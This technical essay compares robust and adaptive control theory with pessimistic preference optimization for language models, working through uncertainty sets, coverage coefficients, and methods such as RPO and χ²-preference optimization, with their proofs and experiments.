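### Adaptive controllers and unmodelled dynamics

A designer who doesn't want to give up performance to guard against a large set of possible plants might let the controller learn the plant while it runs. Adaptive controllers adjust their own gains until the plant behaves like a chosen reference model. By 1980, several had stability proofs for plants with unknown parameters. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree, which determines how quickly its response falls off at high frequencies. No one knows this for a physical plant, because the model always omits some fast dynamics.

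In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) tested what happens when the assumption fails. Their controller had two adjustable gains and was based on a plant model of 2/(s + 1). The simulated plant also contained the factor 229/(s² + 30s + 229), a fast, well-damped response that an engineer might reasonably ignore. The loop became unstable when the reference signal included a sine wave at 16.1 radians per second, but it remained stable with a slightly larger wave at 8 radians per second.

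Disturbances at the output were worse. With a constant reference and a small sine wave at 8 radians per second added to the output, the loop seemed to settle, but one gain kept drifting until the system became unstable. A constant disturbance eventually had the same effect. This happened because the adaptation rule multiplies the error by other signals in the loop and integrates the product. If a persistent disturbance appears in both the error and those signals, the product has a non-zero average and the integral grows without limit. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that a smaller disturbance only delays the instability.

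In a commentary printed with the paper, Åström offered a different diagnosis. A constant reference signal can determine only one gain, but this controller was adjusting two, so they could drift along a line of equally good settings. A strong enough reference signal at a low frequency would determine both. If no such signal is available, the controller can add one or stop adapting, following the rule "don't fit a model to bad data". Rohrs and colleagues accepted that richer signals help, but warned that the tolerable modelling error might still be extremely small. They also noted that the sine waves that destabilized their loop counted as rich by the usual definition.

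Later work partly resolved the disagreement. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues prove that an adaptive controller that keeps its adjusted gains inside a fixed boundary is robust to unmodelled dynamics. Their proof covers linear plants whose full state the controller can measure, the same condition that LQR's margins required.

### Errors in the controller itself

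H-infinity and μ designs guard against errors in the plant model, but they usually assume the controller is implemented exactly. *Robust, fragile, or optimal?* (Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1997) gave examples of optimal and robust controllers that became unstable after tiny changes to their own coefficients. One H-infinity design could apparently tolerate changes of only 0.00002%, and a μ design for a magnetic suspension only 1.5 × 10⁻¹³%.

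Objections soon followed in *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Makila, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998). Makila called the problem well known, blamed the choice of examples, and suggested that a different optimization criterion or implementation would fix it. Keel and Bhattacharyya disagreed with each point.

*Fragility problem revisited*, by Moreira and Basilio, later recalculated the tolerances. Keel and Bhattacharyya had measured the smallest destabilizing change relative to the norm of the whole coefficient vector. The magnetic suspension controller's coefficients range from about 1,500 to 8 × 10¹⁷, so a change that was tiny relative to the largest coefficient was an 80% change to the smallest. If every coefficient may vary by the same percentage, the controller tolerates 6.58%, so the most dramatic figure overstated its fragility.

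The first design remained fragile, with a tolerance of 0.0377%. Its designers had maximized the gain margin, achieving 3.5, but that criterion did not protect the loop against a fall in gain, and a fall of 0.08% was enough to destabilize it. When Moreira and Basilio instead minimized the peak sensitivity for the same plant, the controller was stable for gains between 0.75 and 1.50 times the nominal value and tolerated 14.2% changes in its coefficients. They therefore blamed the criterion and not H-infinity optimization. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but the original controller was also optimal for a robustness criterion that had seemed sensible.

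### The comparison with preference optimization

Each of these elements of control theory has a counterpart in preference optimization. The learned reward corresponds to the nominal model, since the policy is optimal for the learned reward but not necessarily for r*. Fitting the reward to comparisons corresponds to state estimation, which turns noisy measurements into the quantity the optimizer uses. The statistical uncertainty set around the learned reward corresponds to the norm ball. A pessimistic policy resembles an H-infinity controller because both are designed for the worst case in a set.

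If the comparison holds, the shape of the set should matter as much as its size. In the earlier example, pessimism ruled out the higher-scoring long answer because the set allowed its score to be wrong independently of the short answer's. If the developers knew that any error would shift both scores equally, as with the non-negative constant, the long answer would be better in every case and pessimism would lead to it without losing performance. A trade-off between performance and robustness also appears when policies for physical systems are learned from data. *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations* (Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti, 2021) limited how sharply a learned policy could react to changes in its measurements. In the paper's simulations, greater robustness to adversarial measurement errors always came with worse performance when there were no errors.

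The comparison with control fails on instability, because the standard preference problem is a single decision. The policy responds to a prompt and receives a reward, with no feedback through which errors could build up. If the learned reward were within ε of r* for every response, the policy that maximized it would lose at most 2ε of true reward, because the learned reward could overrate the chosen response by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε. In Doyle's counterexample, by contrast, a 6% error in gain leads to unlimited loss. The danger in preference optimization is that ε may be very large for responses unlike those in the data. Bode's integral also has no obvious counterpart in this setting. Repeated rounds of labelling and training do form a loop, and for them the adaptive controllers of Rohrs and colleagues may be the closer parallel.

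Another difference is how the set can be checked. Engineers measured the X-29's stability margins in flight, and the curves closely matched the loop Stein had derived from Bode's integral. An uncertainty set for rewards comes from a statistical model, usually Bradley-Terry. As comparisons accumulate, the set shrinks around the reward that best explains them under that model, even if people don't choose the way the model assumes. New comparisons can show that the model predicts choices badly, but r* can't be measured from them.

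## How a pessimistic guarantee is built from preference data

Because nobody can measure r* directly, a designer has to build the uncertainty set from the comparisons that trained the reward model. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a recipe that applies to any class of rewards, from linear functions to neural networks:

1. Fit a reward model r̂ by maximum likelihood, as in ordinary training.
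2. Gather every reward in the class that explains the recorded choices nearly as well as r̂ does. These rewards form the uncertainty set.
3. Score each policy by the lowest average reward that any member of the set gives it, measured against a fixed baseline policy.
4. Choose the policy with the highest score.

### Rewards that explain the choices nearly as well

"Nearly as well" means that the log-probability of the recorded choices is at most ζ lower than under r̂. Suppose 100 people compare two responses and 60 prefer the first. The best fit gives the first response a lead of log(60/40), or 0.41 points. With ζ = 2, the set contains rewards that give the first response a lead anywhere from about 0 to 0.82. If 600 out of 1,000 people prefer the first response, the best fit is the same, but the range shrinks to between 0.28 and 0.54.

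If a response was never compared with another, its reward doesn't affect the probability of the recorded choices, so it can take any value the reward class allows. The set of plausible rewards is therefore wider where there are fewer comparisons. The designer doesn't have to specify in advance which responses are risky.

The slack ζ has to be large enough to let r* in. The fitted model always explains the recorded choices at least as well as r* does, because it also fits some of the noise, and a flexible class can fit more noise than a simple one. Zhan and colleagues set

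ζ = c · log(𝒩/δ),

where 𝒩 is roughly the number of distinguishable rewards in the class and c is a constant whose value the theorem leaves open. The set then contains r* with probability at least 1 − δ. For a linear class, log 𝒩 is roughly proportional to the number of features. All of this presupposes realizability, since no amount of slack can admit a true reward that lies outside the class.

### Why the score needs a baseline

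People's choices depend only on differences in reward, which complicates finding a worst case. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 5, and the data establish with certainty that one response is exactly one point better than another. The set of reward functions consistent with the data still includes some that score the pair 1 and 0, 3 and 2, or 5 and 4. The better response's reward could be anything from 1 to 5, even though nothing that matters for the choice is uncertain. Subtracting the other response's reward first removes this ambiguity, because the difference is 1 for every reward function in the set.

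Subtracting the baseline policy's average reward has the same effect for whole policies. Zhan and colleagues recommend using as the baseline the policy that wrote one of the two responses in each compared pair. The baseline scores zero against itself under every reward, so the policy with the highest worst-case score must score at least zero under every reward in the set. If r* is in the set, the policy their method chooses therefore cannot do worse than the baseline.

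### The proof

Write V(π; r) for the average of r under policy π minus its average under the baseline. Let π̂ be the policy that the method chooses and π* any comparator policy, and let every minimum and maximum run over the uncertainty set. If the set contains r*, then

J(π*) − J(π̂) = V(π*; r*) − V(π̂; r*)

≤ V(π*; r*) − min V(π̂; r)

≤ V(π*; r*) − min V(π*; r)

≤ max V(π*; r) − min V(π*; r).

The baseline cancels in the first line. The second line holds because the minimum over a set that contains r* cannot exceed the value at r*. The third holds because π̂ has the highest worst-case score of any policy, so its minimum is at least that of π*. The fourth again uses r*'s membership in the set. The final expression is the set's width along the comparator policy, meaning how much that policy's lead over the baseline varies across the set.

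Pessimism has an advantage over ordinary training because its bound does not include the width along π̂ itself. The corresponding bound for a policy that simply maximizes r̂ also includes the amount by which r̂ overrates that policy. This term is dangerous because maximizing r̂ tends to select policies that r̂ overrates.

So far the argument involves no statistics. What remains is to show that the width is small, and here Zhan and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

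J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ C · κ · √(c · log(𝒩/δ) / n).

Here n is the number of comparisons, c is again an unspecified constant, and C, a relative of the coverage coefficient, is large when the data say little about π*. The factor κ comes from the logistic curve. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, it equals

κ = 2 + exp(r_max) + exp(−r_max),

which is about 150 for r_max = 5 and 22,000 for r_max = 10. A response with a lead of five points wins 99.3% of comparisons and one with a lead of six points wins 99.8%, so it takes a great many comparisons to tell the two apart. The number of comparisons needed for a given shortfall grows with κ².

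Zhan and colleagues also point out that finding the policy with the best worst case is computationally hard in general. Later methods mostly use sets or penalties whose worst case can be worked out by hand.

### Two responses with unequal uncertainty

The simplest such set gives each response its own interval. Suppose a reward model scores response A 0.6 ± 0.1 and response B 0.9 ± 0.6. Ordinary training favours B. The lowest possible values are 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, so a pessimistic method favours A.

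The guarantee holds only if both true values lie in their intervals. A is then worth at least 0.5, but it can be up to 1 point worse than B, which might be worth 1.5. The proof above gives a looser limit of 1.2, the width of B's interval.

Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, derive the trained policy for interval sets. If u(x, y) is the half-width of a response's interval, its worst-case reward is r̂(x, y) − u(x, y). The usual formula then changes only in that each response's probability is multiplied by exp(−u(x, y)/β) and rescaled. Developers can apply this correction to a model already trained with DPO. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that writes A and B equally often, ordinary training favours B by 20 to 1, while the corrected policy favours A by about 7 to 1.

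The half-widths must also come from the comparisons. Ahmed and colleagues treat responses as points in a network, link any two that people have compared, and fix the overall level of the rewards by making them add up to zero for each prompt. Responses with few links get wide intervals. If A and B were the only two responses, their intervals would have the same width, because their errors would always be equal and opposite. For A to have a narrower interval than B, there must be other responses that people have often compared with A and seldom with B.

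The theorem requires every response to be connected to every other through a chain of comparisons. That is plausible for a short list of options but not for a language model, which can write far more responses than anyone will ever compare. In a small simulated grid with risky and safe moves, the method earned 6.9% more than DPO and violated the constraints 73% less often. For a language model with half a billion parameters, Ahmed and colleagues replaced the half-width with an ambiguity score based on the model's probabilities. The theorem does not cover this score. The model's accuracy at identifying preferred responses stayed at 58%.

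The choice of baseline can matter as much as the intervals. If the data determined only B's lead over A, the intervals above would put that lead anywhere between −0.4 and 1.0. The method would then pick A if A is the baseline, since A scores 0 and B scores −0.4, but it would pick B if B is the baseline, since B scores 0 and A scores −1.0. Whenever the set leaves open whether another response is better than the baseline, this kind of pessimistic method picks the baseline. This is safe if the baseline is good, but a sensible-looking result may come more from the baseline than from the comparisons.

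### Linear rewards

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, had earlier solved the case in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features,

r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y).

The feature vector φ(x, y) might be the list of numbers that a language model computes just before its last layer, and the weights θ are what the comparisons have to determine. Let Σ be the average, over all compared pairs, of the outer product of the pair's feature difference with itself. It records the directions in which compared responses differed. With high probability, the fitted weights θ̂ satisfy

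√[(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(θ̂ − θ*)] ≤ f,

where θ* are the true weights, λ is a small positive number that keeps the calculation well behaved, and f shrinks roughly like √(d/n) for d features if λ is small enough.

The weights that satisfy this condition form an ellipsoid around θ̂. It is short in directions in which the compared responses varied a lot, and long in the others. The lowest value over an ellipsoid has an exact formula, so a policy with average features φ̄ gets the score

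(φ̄ − v) · θ̂ − f · √[(φ̄ − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(φ̄ − v)].

The vector v is the baseline, and Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data. The first term is the estimated lead over the baseline, and the second is a penalty for moving in directions where the data provide little information.

Suppose responses have two features, correctness and length, and the compared pairs have a mean squared difference of 1 in correctness but only 0.01 in length. Suppose also that the two differences are uncorrelated, λ is negligible, and f = 0.1. A policy that is one unit more correct than the baseline then has a penalty of 0.1, while one that is one unit longer has a penalty of 1. If the fitted weights are 0.5 for correctness and 0.8 for length, ordinary training favors the longer policy. The pessimistic scores are 0.4 for the more correct policy and −0.2 for the longer one.

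By the proof above, the shortfall against a comparator is at most twice the comparator's penalty. Zhu and colleagues show that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor across all problems with the same degree of coverage.

Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses that shows why the correction can be necessary. A policy that maximizes the reward fitted by ordinary maximum likelihood stays at least 0.1 below the optimum on average, however many comparisons there are. The pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. In simulations of this problem with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeated 100 times at each size, the fitted weights converged by the measure that defines the ellipsoid, but the policy based on them did not improve. This can happen because that measure gives little weight to directions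 in which the data hardly vary, and an error in one of those directions can decide which response scores highest.

This shows that maximum likelihood can fail, not that it usually does. Zhu and colleagues connect it with the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured, but the connection is loose. Their policy always gives the highest-scoring response and their features are fixed, whereas developers penalize departures from the reference policy and usually train the whole network. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge both differences. They also acknowledge that the ellipsoid cannot be applied directly to a neural network, and suggest that the usual KL penalty has a similar effect by keeping the policy near the data.

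### DPO with an imitation term

A practical method for large models came from replacing the sharp cut-off ζ with a price. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) look for the policy π that maximizes

min over r of { η · [V(π; r) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)] + L(r) },

where L(r) is the ordinary reward-model loss on the comparisons. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The minimum now runs over all rewards in the class, but a reward that makes the policy look bad counts for little if it also explains the choices badly. A larger η makes the method more pessimistic.

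This still looks hard to compute. Suppose, however, that one may swap the order and first find the best policy for each r. That policy, π_r, is the exact solution from which DPO starts, in which dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Putting it back leaves the expression in square brackets equal to the average, over responses y₀ from the baseline policy, of β log Z(x) − r(x, y₀). The identity behind DPO, r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z, turns this into −β log[π_r(y₀|x)/π_ref(y₀|x)]. The reference policy is fixed, so the whole problem comes down to minimizing

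DPO loss + η · β · average of −log π(y₀|x).

The added term is the standard loss for training a model to imitate the baseline's responses. Liu and colleagues call the method regularized preference optimization, or RPO, and use the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline. DPO already computes the probabilities of those responses, so the extra term adds almost no computation.

The swap is valid if the class of rewards is convex, which roughly means that averaging two rewards in the class gives another reward in the class. Linear classes have this property, but the neural networks that developers train generally do not.

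A small example shows what the extra term can do. A prompt has three possible responses, a, b and c, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The dataset consists of a single comparison, in which someone preferred a to b. The DPO loss is then

log(1 + (π(b)/π(a))^β),

which is smallest when π(b) = 0 and π(a) is anything above zero. A policy that writes a half the time and c half the time therefore has a perfect loss, although c is the worst response and appears nowhere in the data. Its average true reward is 0.5, compared with 0.675 for the reference policy. Adding −log π(a) to the loss removes the ambiguity and pushes π(a) to 1.

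The KL penalty behind DPO doesn't prevent this. After a single comparison in which a is preferred to b, the maximum-likelihood estimate is that a is infinitely better than b, and no finite penalty can offset an infinite reward. Liu and colleagues show that in each training step, β changes only the size of DPO's adjustment to an example, while the imitation term changes its direction.

Imitation keeps the model close to what people chose, including their mistakes. The example favors imitation because the one recorded choice happened to be correct. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person would prefer b to a 38% of the time. If that had been the recorded choice, RPO would have put all its probability on b and ended up with a true reward of 0.5, below the reference policy's.

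For the original max-min problem, Liu and colleagues prove that with β = 1/√n and a suitable η, the shortfall against any comparator π* is at most

[√6 · (1 + exp(R))² · (C² + 1) · ι + 4 · KL(π* ‖ π_ref)] / (4√n).

R is the largest possible reward, C is the same coverage measure as in Zhan and colleagues' bound, and ι = √log(𝒩/δ). The bound also holds for RPO when the swap is valid. The proof again uses the optimality of π̂ and the assumption that r* belongs to the class.

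Taken literally, the formula gives only a weak guarantee. With R = 5, C = 1, ι = 1 and no KL term, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most one point takes about 750 million comparisons. Much of that number comes from a loose step in the proof, which bounds two factors of the logistic curve's slope separately. Bounding their product instead replaces (1 + exp(R))², about 22,000, with Zhan and colleagues' κ of 150, and reduces the requirement to about 34,000 comparisons. Real datasets can be that large, but ι = 1 is unrealistically low for a neural network, which can represent an enormous number of different rewards, and the requirement grows with ι². The bound is better evidence of how the shortfall shrinks with more data than of its size for any particular model.

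Liu and colleagues tested RPO on two series of models with about 7 billion parameters. They chose η = 0.005 by comparing results on test data instead of using the theorem's formula. GPT-4 judged responses to 150 held-out prompts in each series and preferred RPO to DPO 56% of the time in one and 54% in the other. With so few prompts, chance could produce margins of that size. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a larger benchmark of chat responses that corrects for length, the win rate against GPT-4 rose from 21.2% to 23.3% in one series and from 15.4% to 15.5% in the other.

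They also report that RPO kept the probability of the preferred responses higher during training, and treat this as a sign of less overoptimization. But the imitation term directly rewards that probability, so the probability would have risen whether or not the model's own responses improved.

### Uncertainty as a probability distribution

Instead of drawing a boundary around the plausible rewards, one can give each response a probability distribution over its possible rewards. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a pessimistic score from such a distribution p. They imagine an adversary who replaces p with some other distribution Q to make the average reward low, but has to pay β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The adversary's best choice is to shift probability towards low rewards in proportion to exp(−r/β), and the resulting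 score is

r̃ = −β · log(average of exp(−r/β) under p).

If p is a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of exp(−r/β) is exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −β gives

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β).

Ordinary training can then use this number in place of the learned reward, with no further search for the worst case.

If the uncertainties of A and B are instead standard deviations, A's score is 0.6 − 0.005/β and B's is 0.9 − 0.18/β. With β = 0.1, the scores are 0.55 and −0.9, so A wins, as it did with intervals. With β = 1, they are 0.595 and 0.72, so B wins. The scores are equal when β is about 0.58. Unlike the interval method, this one will choose an uncertain response if its mean is high enough, and β determines how high the mean must be.

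The same β also sets the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Lowering it lets the policy move further away and makes the score penalize uncertain responses more heavily. Hahami and colleagues say that they used one coefficient for both only for simplicity and that the two could differ.

The formula also connects three rules that developers already used with ensembles (groups of reward models trained for the same task). r̃ approaches the average of the models' scores as β grows without limit, and the lowest score as β approaches zero. The third rule, the average minus a multiple of the variance, is the Gaussian formula with 1/(2β) replaced by a freely chosen multiple.

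The Gaussian formula can give too low a value when the scores are far from normally distributed. Suppose eight of ten models score a response 1 and two score it 0. With β = 0.1, the exact formula gives 0.16, while the Gaussian one gives −0.09, which is lower than any of the ten scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian version for small ensembles, because a few scores are not enough to estimate the distribution's finer shape. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% with five models and normally distributed scores.

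Some methods are pessimistic in less obvious ways. For example, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding et al., 2025) shows that its penalty on responses with unusual internal representations is equivalent to a pessimistic objective.

Unlike the 0.5 for A, the Gaussian score r̃ is not a guaranteed floor, because a normal distribution has no lowest value and the true reward can always fall below r̃. The score also depends on how accurate σ is. An ordinary reward model outputs a single number with no σ, and an ensemble's spread measures how much its members disagree, so it misses any error they share.

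### Assumptions at each step

The main argument uses the assumptions in the first five rows of this table. The last three apply only to the methods named there.

| Step | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Collecting comparisons | The compared pairs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. People choose according to one reward r*, by the Bradley-Terry formula or another known one. |
| Fitting the reward | The class of rewards contains r*. All rewards lie within a known range. The fitting procedure finds the most likely reward. |
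| Forming the set | The slack ζ is large enough for the set to contain r*, which then holds with probability 1 − δ and not with certainty. |
| Scoring policies | The prompts used for scoring have the same distribution as those the model will face. The designer can calculate or sample the baseline's average reward. |
| Choosing the policy | The search finds the best worst-case score. The policies it considers include the comparator, and the data cover the comparator well enough for the width to be small. |
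| Interval sets | A chain of comparisons connects every response to every other. |
| DPO with imitation | The class of rewards permits the swap of minimum and maximum. |
| Gaussian score | The distribution of each response's reward is close to normal, and its standard deviation matches the reward model's real errors. |

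## How the guarantee depends on data coverage and the penalty

The bounds in the previous section weaken as the comparator policy moves away from the responses in the data. The coverage coefficient measures this effect exactly, and deriving the link between the two takes a few lines.

### How reward errors carry over to a new policy

A reward model learns from the reference policy's responses, so fitting keeps its errors small on average over those responses. A new policy π writes the same responses with different frequencies. Let e be the error in the learned lead of response y over a second response from the reference policy, and let w = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Then

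average of |e| under π = average of w·|e| under π_ref

≤ √(average of w² under π_ref) · √(average of e² under π_ref)

= √C(π) · ε.

The second line follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. In the third, ε is the root-mean-square error under the reference policy, and C(π) is the coverage coefficient of π. C(π) appears there because averaging w² under π_ref gives the same number as averaging w under π. With ε = 0.1 and C = 100, the bound is 1.0, ten times the error developers would measure on the reference policy's responses.

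This worst case can occur. Suppose the reference policy produces a certain response 1% of the time, and the reward model is wrong by one point on that response and exact on all others. The reward model's root-mean-square error under the reference policy is √0.01, or 0.1. A policy that always produces that response has C = 100 and an error of one point every time.

The reference policy has a coefficient of 1. For best-of-n sampling, the coefficient is n²/(2n − 1) if no two responses tie, so choosing the best of 200 responses gives about 100. Training can produce a much larger coefficient, because the probability of a response is a product over its tokens (the words or word fragments that the model writes one at a time). If each of 200 tokens independently contributes a factor of 1.05, the coefficient is about 17,000.

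### Coverage of one policy or of every policy

For a policy π̂ that simply maximizes the learned reward, applying the inequality twice gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ [√C(π*) + √C(π̂)] · ε.

Anyone using the bound can choose a comparator π* with a small coefficient. But the second coefficient belongs to the policy that training produces, and without further restrictions one has to assume that this is the worst policy in the class. A guarantee that depends only on the comparator's coefficient relies on single-policy concentrability, while one that depends on the worst policy's coefficient relies on all-policy concentrability. The number of comparisons needed for a given ε grows in proportion to the coefficient, so if the comparator has C = 4 and the worst policy has C = 10,000, the all-policy guarantee needs 2,500 times as many comparisons.

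*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that DPO and similar offline methods need the stronger, global kind of coverage to converge to the optimal policy. Partial coverage is enough for reinforcement learning that samples new responses during training.

The earlier proof showed that pessimism removes the second coefficient. Zhan and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues use explicit uncertainty sets for this, an approach that *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) calls "not implementable". Huang and colleagues instead build the pessimism into the penalty for deviating from the reference policy.

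### Why the KL penalty is too weak

A penalty can replace an uncertainty set only if it grows as fast as the potential error √C · ε, and the KL divergence does not. Suppose a policy puts half its probability on one response and otherwise matches the reference policy. If the reference policy produces that response once in a thousand times, the KL divergence is 2.8 and C is about 250. If it produces the response once in a million times, the KL divergence is 6.2 and C is about 250,000. The potential error grows 32-fold between these cases, while the penalty only slightly more than doubles.

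The χ² divergence (chi-squared divergence) does keep pace, because it is a rescaled coverage coefficient:

D_χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ · average of (w − 1)² under π_ref = (C(π) − 1)/2.

If rewards lie between 0 and R, the policy that is optimal under a KL penalty can make a response up to exp(R/β) times as likely as under the reference policy. Under a χ² penalty, the limit is 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11. Suppose the reference policy produces a response once in 100,000 samples, and the reward model scores that response 1 and every other response 0. The KL-penalized policy produces it 18% of the time, and the χ²-penalized policy at most 0.011% of the time.

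A larger β would also restrain the KL-penalized policy, but it would make the policy less reliable at choosing the better of two responses that the data cover well. Lowering the policy's limit to 11 requires β = 0.42. Suppose the reference policy writes two responses equally often, and one is a point better. With a KL penalty and β = 0.42, the trained policy picks the better one 92% of the time. With the penalty that Huang and colleagues use, which combines χ² with KL, it does so 99.97% of the time at β = 0.1. The combined penalty restrains the policy more on rare responses and less on common ones. The norm balls of H-infinity control could have a similar mismatch, allowing too much deviation in some directions and too little in others.

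### χ²-preference optimization

The method, χPO for short, changes one function in the DPO loss. As Huang and colleagues define it, training minimizes

−log σ( clip[ β φ(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β φ(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ] ), with φ(z) = z + log z.

DPO uses log z in place of φ(z). The clip keeps the difference between two responses' implicit rewards between −2R and 2R. With β = 0.1, making a response 100 times as likely as it is under the reference model raises its implicit reward by 0.46 points in DPO and by 10.4 points in χPO. If true rewards span only one point, χPO can explain people's choices without such a large change.

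The function φ comes from penalizing the policy by β times the sum of the χ² and KL divergences. The optimal policy then satisfies

r(x, y) = β φ(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + Z(x),

and the last term cancels between two responses, as it did in DPO. The χ² part supplies the pessimism. The KL part is there for a technical reason: a pure χ² penalty can push some probabilities to exactly zero, and then this formula no longer recovers the reward. Huang and colleagues show that the KL part can have any positive weight up to that of the χ² part without changing the guarantee by more than a small constant factor.

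The theorem assumes that the preference data are Bradley-Terry choices between responses from the reference policy. It also assumes realizability, meaning that the policy class Π contains the policy that would be optimal under this penalty if r* were known. Finally, it assumes that, for every policy in Π, the implicit rewards βφ of any two responses to the same prompt differ by at most V.

The second assumption limits every probability ratio to roughly V/β and so guarantees some coverage of every policy. Huang and colleagues argue that this does not assume the problem away, because χ²-penalized policies satisfy the limit anyway and the restriction excludes nothing the method needs. DPO's policy class could not be restricted this way, since it has to include policies with ratios as large as exp(R/β).

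To state the result compactly, let

s = V · exp(2R) · √(log(|Π|/δ)/n),

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class and n the number of comparisons. Their Theorem 3.1 then establishes that, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all comparators at once,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ constant · [ s·√C(π*) + β·C(π*) + s²/β ].

The first term is the error in judging the comparator. The second is the bias from penalizing a policy that may deserve its high reward. The third is what remains of overoptimization. It does not contain C(π̂), and the reason is a short piece of algebra. The trained policy is optimal for its own implicit reward minus the penalty, so the proof can subtract the penalty on π̂ from the possible error on π̂. Leaving out constants, the result is

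ε·√C(π̂) − (β/2)·C(π̂) ≤ ε²/(2β),

whatever C(π̂) is. With ε = β = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.05. No such limit exists for the KL penalty, because C can grow without bound while the KL divergence hardly changes.

The conclusion about KL applies when the KL penalty is used alone and performance is measured by true reward. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead measures reward minus the penalty. Its KL method subtracts an uncertainty estimate from each response's score before applying the penalty. The guarantee then needs coverage of only one policy, and the number of samples grows like 1/(target error) instead of 1/(target error)². For a group of penalties that includes χ², the paper obtains the same rate without this pessimism or any coverage condition. This fits the limit of 1 + R/β,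 which keeps every policy worth considering close to the data. But because the paper's measure subtracts the penalty, true reward lost by staying near the reference policy does not count as a shortfall.

### The summarization experiment

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with human comparisons of their summaries. The reference policy was a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, and the training set had about 92,900 comparisons. GPT-4o judged the trained models' summaries of 512 posts against summaries from the dataset. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the trained models won, averaged over three training runs, with standard errors.

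| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

In the first row, which is the standard setup for DPO, the two methods are practically equal. χPO does better when β is too small or training goes on too long, so the experiment is stronger evidence for robustness than for higher peak quality. χPO still loses 8.5 points between one and four passes at β = 0.05, so it reduces overoptimization but doesn't eliminate it.

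Most of the experiments tested a slightly modified version of the method in the theorem. Because the ratio z made training unstable, Huang and colleagues allowed a gentler function, roughly z^(1/4) plus a multiple of log z, and chose between versions with a small search for each setting. Judging by the parameters they list, only the runs with β = 0.05 and two passes used the theorem's function, z + log z. They state, without writing out the proof, that the gentler penalties have similar guarantees with slower rates. The search may have given χPO a small advantage, since DPO has no corresponding parameters to tune.

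The theorem also applies to the exact minimum of the loss, but training may stop well short of it. For a version with a separate reward model, Huang and colleagues add the optimizer's shortfall directly to the bound, so finishing 0.2 below the best achievable value adds 0.2 regardless of the number of comparisons. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) also includes an optimization error in its guarantee for a constrained form of preference training.

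### The size of the bound

With the best choice of β, the bound on the shortfall is a constant times s·√C. Take R = 2, V = 4, C = 10, log(|Π|/δ) = 10 and a target shortfall of 0.1. Ignoring the constant, the number of comparisons has to be

V² · exp(4R) · C · log(|Π|/δ) / 0.1² = 16 × 2,981 × 10 × 10 / 0.01,

or about 480 million. Huang and colleagues' appendix gives the constant as 68, which enters squared and raises the requirement to about 2.2 trillion.

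Even these inputs are favorable, since a logarithm of 10 allows for at most about 22,000 policies. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters has so many possible settings that the logarithm is about 11 billion, although a finer analysis would count many of those settings as equivalent. With the same illustrative values and the 92,900 comparisons in the summarization experiment, the bound is about 7 points before constants. Rewards between 0 and 2 cannot differ by more than 2, so a bound that large guarantees nothing.

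Some of the excess comes from the proof. The factor exp(4R) reflects the flatness of the logistic curve, as κ did in Zhan and colleagues' bound. Huang and colleagues regard exponential dependence on R as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model, but the exponent need not be 4R. A later method, described below, has a bound with a factor of exp(R), though for a simpler setting. At R = 2, exp(R) is about 7.4 and exp(4R) is about 2,981.

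A bound this large can't usefully certify a particular model, but it can still show what to change. Halving the bound on the shortfall takes four times as many comparisons. Lowering the comparator's coefficient from 100 to 10, by collecting responses from a policy that already resembles the desired one, reduces the bound as much as collecting ten times as many comparisons. The theory also predicts which method should fail when the penalty is weak, and DPO's collapse at β = 0.005 agrees with that prediction. These uses depend only on how the bound changes with each quantity, though an upper bound can overstate those changes too.

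### Choosing β without knowing the best policy

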